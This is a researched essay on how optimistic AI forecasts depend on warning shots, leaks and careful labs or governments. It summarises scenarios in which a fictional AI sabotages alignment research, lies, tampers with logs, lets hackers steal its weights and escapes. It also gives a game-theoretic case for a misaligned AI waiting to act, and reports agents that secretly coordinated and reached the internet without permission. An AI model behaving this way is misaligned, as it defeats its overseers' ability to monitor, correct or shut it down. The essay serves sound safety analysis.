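# Warning Shots, Leaks and Responsible Leaders in Optimistic AI Scenarios

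## What is a rescuing event, and why do optimistic AI scenarios need one?

A success narrative is a scenario in which people develop very powerful AI and avoid catastrophe. Researchers and forecasters write these scenarios partly because working out in detail how things could go right shows where the good ending depends on luck or on people behaving better than they usually do. Many scenarios depend on a rescuing event partway through that makes the main actors stop rushing and become cautious. For example, engineers catch an AI sabotaging their tests, and the company stops training to find out why.

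The background to these stories is a race among a handful of companies, most of them in northern California, to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The companies increasingly use AI to do the research. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject, though it need not be malicious. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that companies that continue without a solution may build an AI more capable than humanity that would use the matter people are made of for other purposes. He calls this a risk and complains about professors who mistake it for a prediction.

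People inside the companies have the same worry. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Warnings like these can also serve as advertising for a powerful product, but that explanation fits less well for Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, who left the company over the race.

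More than 1,200 employees of the companies explained in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", why the companies don't slow down. They wrote that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this situation a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If two labs each choose between racing and slowing, each lab most prefers to race while the other slows. Its second choice is that both slow, its third is that both race, and its last is to slow alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both race, even though both would prefer that both had slowed.

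The time available for safety work depends on the lead and the length of takeoff. The lead is how many months the front-running developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which may last years or weeks. A company with a nine-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be in front, while one with a three-week lead could hardly finish investigating one bad test result before its rival caught up.

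### Could luck and ordinary effort be enough?

Häggström describes three ways humanity might avoid being overpowered by AI. Progress might stall for technical reasons before AI becomes capable enough, alignment might turn out much easier than expected, or people might stop the AI race until someone can show that continuing is safe. These can also combine, as when a technical delay gives researchers time to solve a fairly hard alignment problem. The first two would save people without any special effort on their part, but stopping the race would take a great deal of effort, so optimistic scenarios include rescuing events to make it believable.

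Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known case in *Success without dignity* (2023) that the world might avoid an AI takeover even if it handles the problem poorly. "Dignity" here means how seriously and competently humanity handles the problem. Karnofsky assumes that the groups working on existential risk from AI don't grow in size or influence and produce no surprising insights, and he still puts the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%. He argues in part that a takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof is on anyone who is certain it will happen.

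Karnofsky's scenario has two stages. First, early systems of roughly human ability might take little effort to align, because training on huge amounts of human text could give them a decent idea of what a supervisor wants, and because companies have commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, to test them thoroughly. Then somebody has to keep less careful developers from releasing something more dangerous, which he thinks could happen in several ways. Someone could find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, or AI could get so good at patching security holes that people can contain even dangerous systems. There could also be a "decisive demonstration of danger", with AI helping to run the campaign that persuades policymakers to set up standards and monitoring.

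A decisive demonstration of danger is effectively a rescuing event. Karnofsky does not claim that every good outcome needs one, and he is right, because if alignment is trivial there is no dangerous course to interrupt. But the bet on easy alignment looks worse now than when he made it. He was reassured that the best models of the time had been trained with only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and so can reward it for fooling its supervisors. He guessed that this would change, and the leading labs now use reinforcement learning heavily. If a writer grants that alignment may be hard, that rivals will keep racing and that nobody will be unusually wise, the story ends badly unless something happens along the way to change people's minds.

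Optimistic scenarios use four kinds of rescuing event. In the first, people catch an AI deceiving them or escaping its confinement, which gives them evidence of misbehaviour. In the second, an insider leaks what a company has kept secret. In the third, a leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety when it could have pressed on. In the fourth, a government imposes rules or orders a stop while stopping still helps. One story can use several of these, as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to both company restraint and government intervention when he writes that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

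### Warning shots and fire alarms

Writers on AI often call visible misbehaviour a warning shot. Here the term means a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people of a larger danger, whether or not it does. Usage varies a lot. The EA Forum's entry *Warning shot* defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of an even worse one by making people more concerned. The explainer site AISafety.info, in *What is a "warning shot"?*, distinguishes a narrow sense, which requires something like mass death, from a broad one, which includes any AI-caused event that inspires concern. If an AI tries to break out and its developers catch it before it does any harm, that is a warning shot only in the broad sense. The broad sense suits success narratives better because it doesn't require mass death.

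A fire alarm is a different idea, and it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did not react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough.

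Yudkowsky thinks people in such a room worry more about looking foolish than about the fire. Each tries to look calm while checking whether the others look calm. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But people leave when it rings, because the alarm creates what game theorists call common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

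A warning shot is evidence of danger, while a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to react. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a lab as a typical warning shot. Its typical fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided most people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. No such agreement has ever existed. Each time AI passed a milestone, such as chess or Go, somebody could argue that the task had been easier than it looked. Yudkowsky expected this to continue until very near the end, and concluded that there would never be a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

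Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, disputes the psychology behind the fire alarm analogy. She argues that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that groups have plenty of other ways to get over the fear of seeming fearful. Later events support her on this point. By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, although there had been no agreed signal. The embarrassment seems mostly gone, at least inside the industry, but the companies are still racing. The analogy is limited because a lab that quits the race lets a rival win, whereas someone who leaves a burning building loses nothing if the others stay.

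### The five steps from event to rescue

For an event to rescue anyone, five things have to happen:

1. A danger shows itself.
2. The right people learn of it.
3. They believe it.
4. Someone with power acts.
5. The action is sufficient and in time.

The steps are easy to see in aviation, which has a longer record of near misses than AI does. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance in the same way on the same approach, and the aircraft hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

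That looks like a failure at step two, but the chain broke at step four too. According to AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the wording of clearances confused its crews, and the FAA reportedly "didn't know what to do with the information". Only the FAA could have changed the wording for everybody, and it had no procedure for using the warning.

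The FAA then set up its own reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the agency that a regulator could not be the one to collect them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976 with a confidential system that now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. This was a good fix for step two, but it did nothing for the later steps.

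Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had more than 15,000 near misses at Washington's Reagan National Airport, 85 of them extremely close, the magazine *Flying* reported. Local controllers had raised concerns about known conflict areas. The FAA had the data but neither analysed them properly nor acted in time, according to the NTSB's summary of its findings, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. The danger had been visible thousands of times to people whose job was to look for it, and the failure came in believing the warnings and acting on them. Step five has also been slow. Eighteen months after the crash, in a *Statement* on the open recommendations (2026), the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, credited Congress with significant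 progress but said the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious gaps. These failures occurred without the pressure of a competitive race.

Both aviation reforms came after a crash. Learning from crashes works when a crash destroys one aircraft and the rest of the industry can study the wreck. An optimistic AI scenario needs a near miss alone to prompt the kind of reform that, in 1974, came only after a plane hit a mountainside.

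*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) applies a similar standard to AI. It counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows. The conditions for that include an event early enough to leave time for prevention, and a policy that has already been worked out and has well-placed advocates.

The four rescuing events cover only part of this chain. Visible misbehaviour is step one, a leak is step two, and either a careful company or a timely government could carry out step four. None of the events covers step three, so the people who see the evidence have to come to believe it on their own. Step five depends heavily on the length of the takeoff and the size of the lead, which good intentions don't change.

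### What counts as exceptional coordination?

Success narratives of this kind are attractive because they supposedly don't need exceptional coordination, meaning cooperation among rivals, companies or states well beyond what they usually manage under similar pressure. One way to test this is to ask whether the actors would normally do what the narrative requires under similar pressure. Answering that involves identifying the actor, what it would give up and which rival would gain, then looking for cases where the same sort of actor faced the same sort of loss. The baseline should be what actors have done, because they can make statements without giving anything up. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made this complaint when lab leaders began calling for restraint in 2026, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

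Some events are clearly ordinary. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its model development after its own agents broke into another company. This was ordinary because firms do stop production lines after accidents, and no rival had to agree to the pause. Signing the July letter was also ordinary. As Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the letter asked the US government to help prepare tools for pacing AI development and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

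The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a success narrative from the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the other end. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because the Chinese would not. The deal is clearly exceptional by comparison, and the group acknowledges this by calling the story a recommendation, not a prediction.

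A rescuing event can complicate the test by changing the pressure itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab races because winning alone beats slowing together. Suppose an incident convinces both labs that the winner would lose control of what it had built. Each lab now prefers slowing together to winning alone, and will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Cooperation then takes no heroism, only confidence that the rival drew the same conclusion, which is the common knowledge Yudkowsky describes. So a story may fairly claim that its event made cooperation ordinary if it shows that both labs became convinced and that each knew this about the other. If the incident convinces only one lab, or the two labs interpret it differently, the story still depends on exceptional coordination that it doesn't show.

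## Which rescuing events do the published scenarios use?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell one story with two endings, both of which follow the same incident. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times until the result seemed plausible. They say they had no particular ending in mind, and they arrived at a disaster. They then wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises, this time setting out to show a more hopeful outcome.

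### Two anomalies and a memo

OpenBrain, the company at the centre of the story, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, are fictional. By September 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. The other American companies are further back, since the models they release in July only come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking roughly 50 times as fast. The people at the company can barely follow what it is doing, and an older, weaker model, Agent-3, does much of the supervision.

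Agent-4 is misaligned, though not dramatically. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, could not tell honesty from the appearance of honesty. As a result, Agent-4 likes completing tasks and advancing AI research, and it regards its written rules roughly as a profit-minded chief executive regards regulations. OpenBrain wants it to design a successor, Agent-5, that will follow those rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

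Two anomalies expose Agent-4. Adding random noise to an AI would normally make it worse at its work, but Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 with added noise do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to quietly sabotage that research. Interpretability probes, which read an AI's internal activity, also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover. Some of that is normal for an AI doing alignment research, but Agent-4 sometimes thinks about these topics during unrelated work.

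Together, the two anomalies suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company, though either alone could be one more unexplained quirk. The human alignment researchers argue this in an internal memo. They want to stop using Agent-4 until they know what is going on, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, a pause could let China take the lead, and Agent-4 already runs much of the company day to day, including its cybersecurity. At this point the leaders know about the danger, but they only half believe in it and don't act.

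### The leak and the vote

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, even though OpenBrain had sidelined or fired AI safety sympathisers in May for fear of leaks, and the government was wiretapping employees by August. The newspaper also reports that Agent-4 has extreme abilities in persuasion and bioweapons and could automate most white-collar jobs.

Earlier warnings in the story change much less than the October article does. In July an outside evaluator further trains a smaller OpenBrain model on public data and finds it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs through the design of a bioweapon. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, relying on its resistance to users' attempts to bypass its safeguards. The October article sets off a huge backlash. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and 20% of Americans name AI as the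 country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House steps in because officials worry about misalignment, jobs, and one private company becoming too powerful. They consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, back off when employees protest, and settle for expanding the government's contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

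The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it further carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would lose America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the work continues at almost full speed.

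In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain changes the written rules and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful. The safety team keeps sending memos, and the company keeps ignoring them. Once Agent-5 exists, it understands what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President rejects them because America is winning. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs make their own deal behind a sham peace agreement, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

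In the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

Everything before the vote is the same in both endings: the anomalies, the memo, the leak, the outcry, the committee and the arguments it hears. Two members would have to change sides to turn one result into the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are present in the race ending too. The leak therefore moves the decision from a few executives to a committee that might decide differently. After that the outcome is close, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why the same fears are enough in one ending and not in the other.

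### What the vote to slow down leads to

OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory bank that its copies share, so half a million of them have to message each other in English on Slack. Many have to invent new lies to maintain old ones. Weaker models that are fast enough to read every message help the alignment team find the lies, which become training data for a lie detector.

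The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise because the secret project had only about ten experienced people. The researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past work. The copies all claim that the research is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another when pressed for details. The team works out that Agent-4 had largely solved how to understand an AI's mind, and had hidden the solution so that it could use it to control its successor. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders, and they shut Agent-4 down. A footnote adds that most people would have been convinced by far less evidence.

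The committee votes before this strong evidence arrives, with only two odd test results and an argument to go on. The contradictory lies come to light only because the company has slowed down, locked the memory and let outsiders in. In the race ending, nobody carries out the investigation that would produce this proof. The committee therefore has to accept the drawbacks of caution before it can find out whether caution was justified.

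The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, so they would notice any serious plotting. But it is still misaligned, and it speeds up AI research only about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027 the lead over DeepCent is gone.

The President makes up for it with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. He in effect closes the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The chief executives agree, accepting token payments and bringing no lawsuits, in return for a place in the merged project. The White House had been considering such a seizure since August, but as a way to beat China.

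The race with China continues. Diplomats discuss a joint pause, a merged research project and an international inspectorate, but the two governments do nothing. DeepCent's engineers have heard about Agent-4 and suspect that their own model is similar, but they can't slow down without falling behind, so the Chinese leadership orders them to use a quick alignment method that looks good to everyone in the room. Meanwhile, hundreds of new researchers at OpenBrain use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. In February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again because it has more computing power. The President, advised by the next model, Safer-3, decides to try to defeat China rather than make a deal, although China is already hinting at war. The leak therefore makes OpenBrain careful for a few months but doesn't stop the US government from racing.

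### What the authors doubt about their own ending

Both endings follow from Agent-3 spotting the sabotage, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman by then, especially at coding and AI research. The writers don't know how much effort or expertise a leading company would put into looking, or how far an AI would have to go out of its way to make its successor loyal to itself. In the story, Agent-4 does poor work on purpose and lies about some of its research, which leaves traces, but perhaps it would hardly need to do either.

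The scenario has an appendix titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", and the plot shows why. By November 2027 a handful of executives and officials control the most powerful AI in the world, and a few of them are fantasising about taking over. They hold back because some are decent people and others fear that their allies, or the AIs, would betray them. A footnote uses C. S. Lewis's word "Conditioners" for people who could mould all later generations as they liked. The misaligned AIs have that power in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee has it in the slowdown ending.

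Another weak point is that Agent-4 puts up with all this. In AI 2027, its individual copies don't mind being switched off, but the collective wants to preserve itself and expand its influence. It also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Yet after the vote it mostly sticks to its assigned tasks until the company shuts it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that an AI in this position probably wouldn't try to escape from its datacentre, because somebody would eventually notice and it has more to gain by staying trusted. They admit they could be wrong. Making a successor loyal might be hard, and a company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty countermeasures that don't work, so getting caught would do the AI little harm. Their argument also depends on trust that Agent-4 has already lost once the memo is out.

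### The same leak with closer rivals and an AI that fights back

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. Agent-4 also does not "go down without a fight", which the project considers plausible for an AI so capable and so misaligned. Some smaller changes help the humans, since alignment is slightly less difficult and the US government reacts more competently.

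At the end of September 2027 the alignment researchers circulate their memo, as before. Agent-4 has already prepared for this. Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4, which does much of the company's cybersecurity work, lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. The hackers don't know that they had help. Inside DeepCent, the stolen copy reaches an agreement with the Chinese model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned and already runs most of DeepCent's research.

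A whistleblower leaks the memo on October 10. OpenBrain locks the shared memory, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other for misalignment under Department of Energy supervision. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human scientists get an ambiguous result. They do conclude that a hostile model could probably protect its goals from any retraining, so the only remedy is to abandon it and train a new one by other methods. The White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4.

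This government acts faster and more firmly than the one in *AI 2027*, even though the evidence is still disputed. But it acts too late, because the copy escaped in the days between the memo and the leak. DeepCent freezes its own copies as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to crypto-mining farms and cloud providers around the world. On November 5, Agent-4 publishes the weights everywhere it can and starts writing to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering to protect them from American domination.

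In terms of the five steps, the danger becomes visible, people learn of it and mostly believe it, and the President acts, but the action turns out to be insufficient. An internal memo warns the AI as well as the executives, at least when the AI monitors the company's network. The Agent-4 of 2025 also monitored the network and could presumably have learned of the memo in the same way. The difference is in the assumption about how it would respond.

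With competitors a month away, no single company feels able to slow down. But the close competition also means that when the government wants to stop the most dangerous model, it has another one almost as good. It soon uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The President in *AI 2027* had no such alternative, and OpenBrain had to go back to a weaker model of its own.

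### Accidents that wake people up

The rescuing event in *AI 2027* is a leaked memo, but other writers use a public disaster. *What success looks like* (2022), by Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, sketches six ways the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) could go well. One of them, "Accident and regulation", takes place around 2040. AI drives cars and runs supply chains, the public gives little attention to AI safety, and companies don't spend money on alignment problems that don't affect their products. Then an AI at a trading firm finds a loophole and makes trades that earn a fortune but crash the stock market. The resulting recession destroys hundreds of millions of jobs and causes humanitarian crises in poor countries.

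AI safety advocates use the outcry to get governments to pass strict rules. Any AI above a certain capability level has to pass a long list of tests before a company can use it, and nobody may use advanced AI for weapons or financial trading. Development slows severely, much more money and talent go into alignment research, and the researchers find much better solutions.

Hobbhahn and colleagues modelled this on nuclear power, where several accidents led to heavy regulation and less use than there might otherwise have been. They still call the story somewhat unlikely, because AI is so useful and covers so many kinds of system that governments would struggle to coordinate regulation. One reader of *What success looks like* went further, arguing in a comment that rules made after an accident are likely to restrict how companies deploy AI, while the danger that Yudkowsky and others worry about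 comes from development. The rules would probably also stay within the field where the accident happened, since a rogue trading program, for example, doesn't give a government an obvious reason to stop companies from building ever larger language models.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario includes a much smaller accident, some months before the memo. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-2, to update the software that runs its medication dispensers. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers, and weeks later extra doses kill four intensive-care patients. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that Neuro-2 knew about the risk and did not tell the engineers.

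The deaths cause protests in several states, on top of months of anger about unemployment. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a long-stalled bill that requires AI companies to hand over their leading models for national security testing, and it approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. The law is broader than the commenter would have predicted, since it covers every leading company and isn't specific to hospitals. But the commenter was right that nobody would slow development. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9% and retrains its model. It can't rule out that the new version is misaligned in some subtler way, but it starts using it internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

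Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a scenario in which deadly AI failures and frightening autonomous weapons persuade the United States and China that they face the same danger. The great powers restrict advanced AI, set up inspections like those for nuclear material, and keep both in place until international projects produce reliably aligned AI. They warn that this works only if every relevant power is highly willing to cooperate and can keep the others in check.

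Another of their sketches has no turning point. Companies test their models constantly, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), emergency plans and off switches. Now and then a model fools some of the tests, but never all of them. These small warning shots are routine, and each leads to a repair. The authors find this more plausible than alignment simply turning out to be easy, but note that it fails if AIs learn to beat the tests faster than people improve them, or if several AIs cooperate to beat them.

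### Careful leaders and good luck

Holden Karnofsky's two earlier success stories involve no accident or leak. He has said that they rely on a leading AI company and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making lots of good choices, one during a fairly gradual takeoff and the other during a more sudden one. In the setting he had worked out beforehand, the company, which he calls Magma, expects it could build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy it. Magma ideally spends that time aligning its systems, protecting them from theft, and making deals with competitors, including mergers. The monitoring organisation tracks other projects and can shut down dangerous ones if it has enough authority.

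Karnofsky's scenario has no rescuing event because the company, Magma, is careful from the beginning. He assumed that Magma and the monitors were good actors and saw each other that way, and he called the setup relatively rosy. Magma also has far more time than OpenBrain, whose lead over DeepCent is two months.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a careful leader, in this case a state. In "Apollo Project for AI", the necessary computing power becomes too expensive for private companies, so governments take over the biggest programmes. One government gets so far ahead that it feels comfortable spending heavily on safety, and it offers other countries its technology if they stop their own programmes. Hobbhahn and colleagues doubt that anyone would get that far ahead. They also note that it is hard to judge who is leading, and that a leader might not use its advantage well.

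In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says he invents such stories because he thinks better with specific examples, not because he believes them as forecasts. He looks for features that recur across the stories, then checks whether he still believes in them when thinking about the real world. One such feature is that nobody steals the AI, and another is that somebody has a way to stop dangerous systems as well as build safe ones. The 2026 scenario, in which a single theft defeats a competent government, supports his point about theft.

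In "Success without dignity" nobody is especially careful, and the good outcome comes mostly from luck. In the interview, Karnofsky said that if the first AIs of roughly human ability turned out to be safe enough to use, companies could set huge numbers of them to work on alignment and do in a few months what would take humans thousands of years. He said there was a lot to hate about this plan, which leaves the problem until the world is already in chaos, but that it could work.

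The "decisive demonstration of danger" in this story differs from a hospital accident or a leaked memo because people would deliberately use the same AIs to produce it. Someone would have to choose this over using the AIs to build stronger AI or make money. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that it matters a lot who has these systems first and what they do with them. His luckiest story requires much less of the leading company than the previous two, but it still requires somebody to make that choice. Karnofsky acknowledged that he has an interest in the question because he is married to Anthropic's president. By the time of a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he worked at Anthropic himself.

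In that later conversation with Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that it could be enough for some companies to be responsible. He said the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and several careful companies could have their AIs detect and counter the rogue ones. Elara-3 tries something like this in the 2026 scenario. It is right about Agent-4, but Agent-4 is more capable and has altered the records, so the scientists can't tell which of the two to believe. Karnofsky's approach presumably works only if the trustworthy AIs are stronger or far more numerous, and a company one month behind can't count on having either advantage.

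### The scenarios side by side

Of the writers covered here, only Kokotajlo and colleagues give the same story two endings, so most of the last column is inferred from the scenarios' plots.

| Scenario | Triggering event | Who acts | What they do | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Anomalies in Agent-4, then a leaked memo | The Oversight Committee, later the President | Slow down, investigate, shut Agent-4 down, take over rivals' computing power | OpenBrain's leaders probably keep using Agent-4. Even with the leak, a vote to continue ends in human extinction or close to it |
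| AI Futures Project, hospital deaths | Four patients die after an AI removes a safety check | NeuroMorph, Congress, the White House | Withdraw the model, require testing, spend more on safety | Less testing and oversight. The race continues either way |
| AI Futures Project, leaked memo | The same memo and leak, with rivals one month behind | The President | Orders the AIs to test each other, then orders Agent-4 shut down | Agent-4 keeps running at OpenBrain. The stolen copy is loose either way |
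| Hobbhahn and colleagues, "Accident and regulation" | A trading AI crashes the world economy | Governments, under pressure from AI safety advocates | Restrict and vet advanced AI | Companies go on neglecting alignment |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, US–China cooperation | Lethal AI failures and autonomous weapons | The great powers | Restrict development and inspect one another | Each country builds transformative AI in its own interest |
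| Hobbhahn and colleagues, "Apollo Project for AI" | None, only a large head start | The leading state | Spends heavily on safety and pays others to stop | Several states race with no time for safety |
| Karnofsky's two earlier stories | None, because the leader is careful already | A leading company and a monitoring body | Align their systems and stop dangerous projects | A less careful developer may deploy first |
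| Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" | Possibly a deliberate demonstration of danger | Whoever controls the first AIs of human ability | Use them for alignment research and persuasion | A cheap alignment method or better computer security might still be enough |

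## Will a dangerous AI misbehave visibly while it can still be stopped?

Scenarios in which a leak or a government reaction prevents disaster assume that a dangerous AI will visibly misbehave while people can still switch it off. Otherwise, whistleblowers would have nothing to leak and governments would have nothing to react to. Some writers on alignment think the most dangerous kind of AI would not misbehave visibly during that period.

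### Why a capable AI would wait

Suppose an AI is misaligned and knows it. If it acts on its own aims today and fails, the developers will retrain or delete it. If it behaves well, they will give it more computing power, more access and more important work, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. An attempt next year would have a better chance than one today.

If a failed attempt gains the AI nothing, waiting is better whenever the chance that a later attempt succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the AI or a successor with the same aims is still around to make it, is greater than the chance of success now. An AI with a 1% chance of success today and a 50% chance in a year does better by waiting, as long as it has more than a 2% chance of lasting the year with its aims intact.

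Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone is not the sort to make a clumsy mistake that gives people time to shut it down. A warning shot would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might then treat it as a problem only with weak AIs. They also doubt that damage grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't wreck a tenth of the planet, so there may be no stage at which AIs are plainly alarming but still too weak to be dangerous.

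If they are right, good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is aligned, because a patient misaligned AI would also pass the tests. The AIs that get caught are those too weak to hide, too impatient to wait, or not trying to hide, and people learn little about the others from catching them.

### Why it might slip anyway

The waiting argument could fail because s may be tiny, given how often companies replace their models. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had moved on to Opus 5 by September. An AI that expects a successor with different aims has little reason to wait. If s in the example falls to 1%, acting now is the better bet, even with only a 1% chance of success. But the AI might pass on its aims, as Agent-4 plans to do, or successors trained in much the same way might end up with much the same aims without any plotting.

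Waiting also takes skill. The AI has to know what its overseers can see, what would alarm them and whether it is in a test. AI abilities are uneven, so a model might be very good at breaking into computers and bad at judging when to act. If AIs become able to do noticeable harm before they become able to hide, there will be a period when they reveal that they are dangerous.

A dangerous AI can avoid acting too early only if every copy is patient. Suppose a company runs 300,000 copies, as OpenBrain does, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something openly hostile. The company should expect about three such acts, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. The 95% figure assumes that copies act independently, which may be wrong for identical models doing similar work. Both figures include acts that nobody notices.

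In a slow takeoff, developers will build and use many models of middling ability before any of them is good at hiding, so there should be plenty of rash ones. In a takeoff of a few weeks, there might be only one or two.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weak AIs misbehave. They list models that cheated on coding problems, lied to their developers or tried in laboratory tests to blackmail the people about to modify them. They complain that people could always explain these cases away by saying that they happened in contrived experiments and in a small fraction of runs, and that perhaps the model was only playing a role. In the summer of 2026 several AIs attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to, so some of those excuses no longer work.

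### What happened at OpenAI

The best-documented case began in a training run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training several research models that it didn't mean to release. It ran them as agents, meaning AIs that carry out long tasks on their own, and each was supposed to work in isolation. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a software store they all used. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to get onto the internet without permission.

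OpenAI had several opportunities to understand what was going on:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet who shouldn't have been there.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
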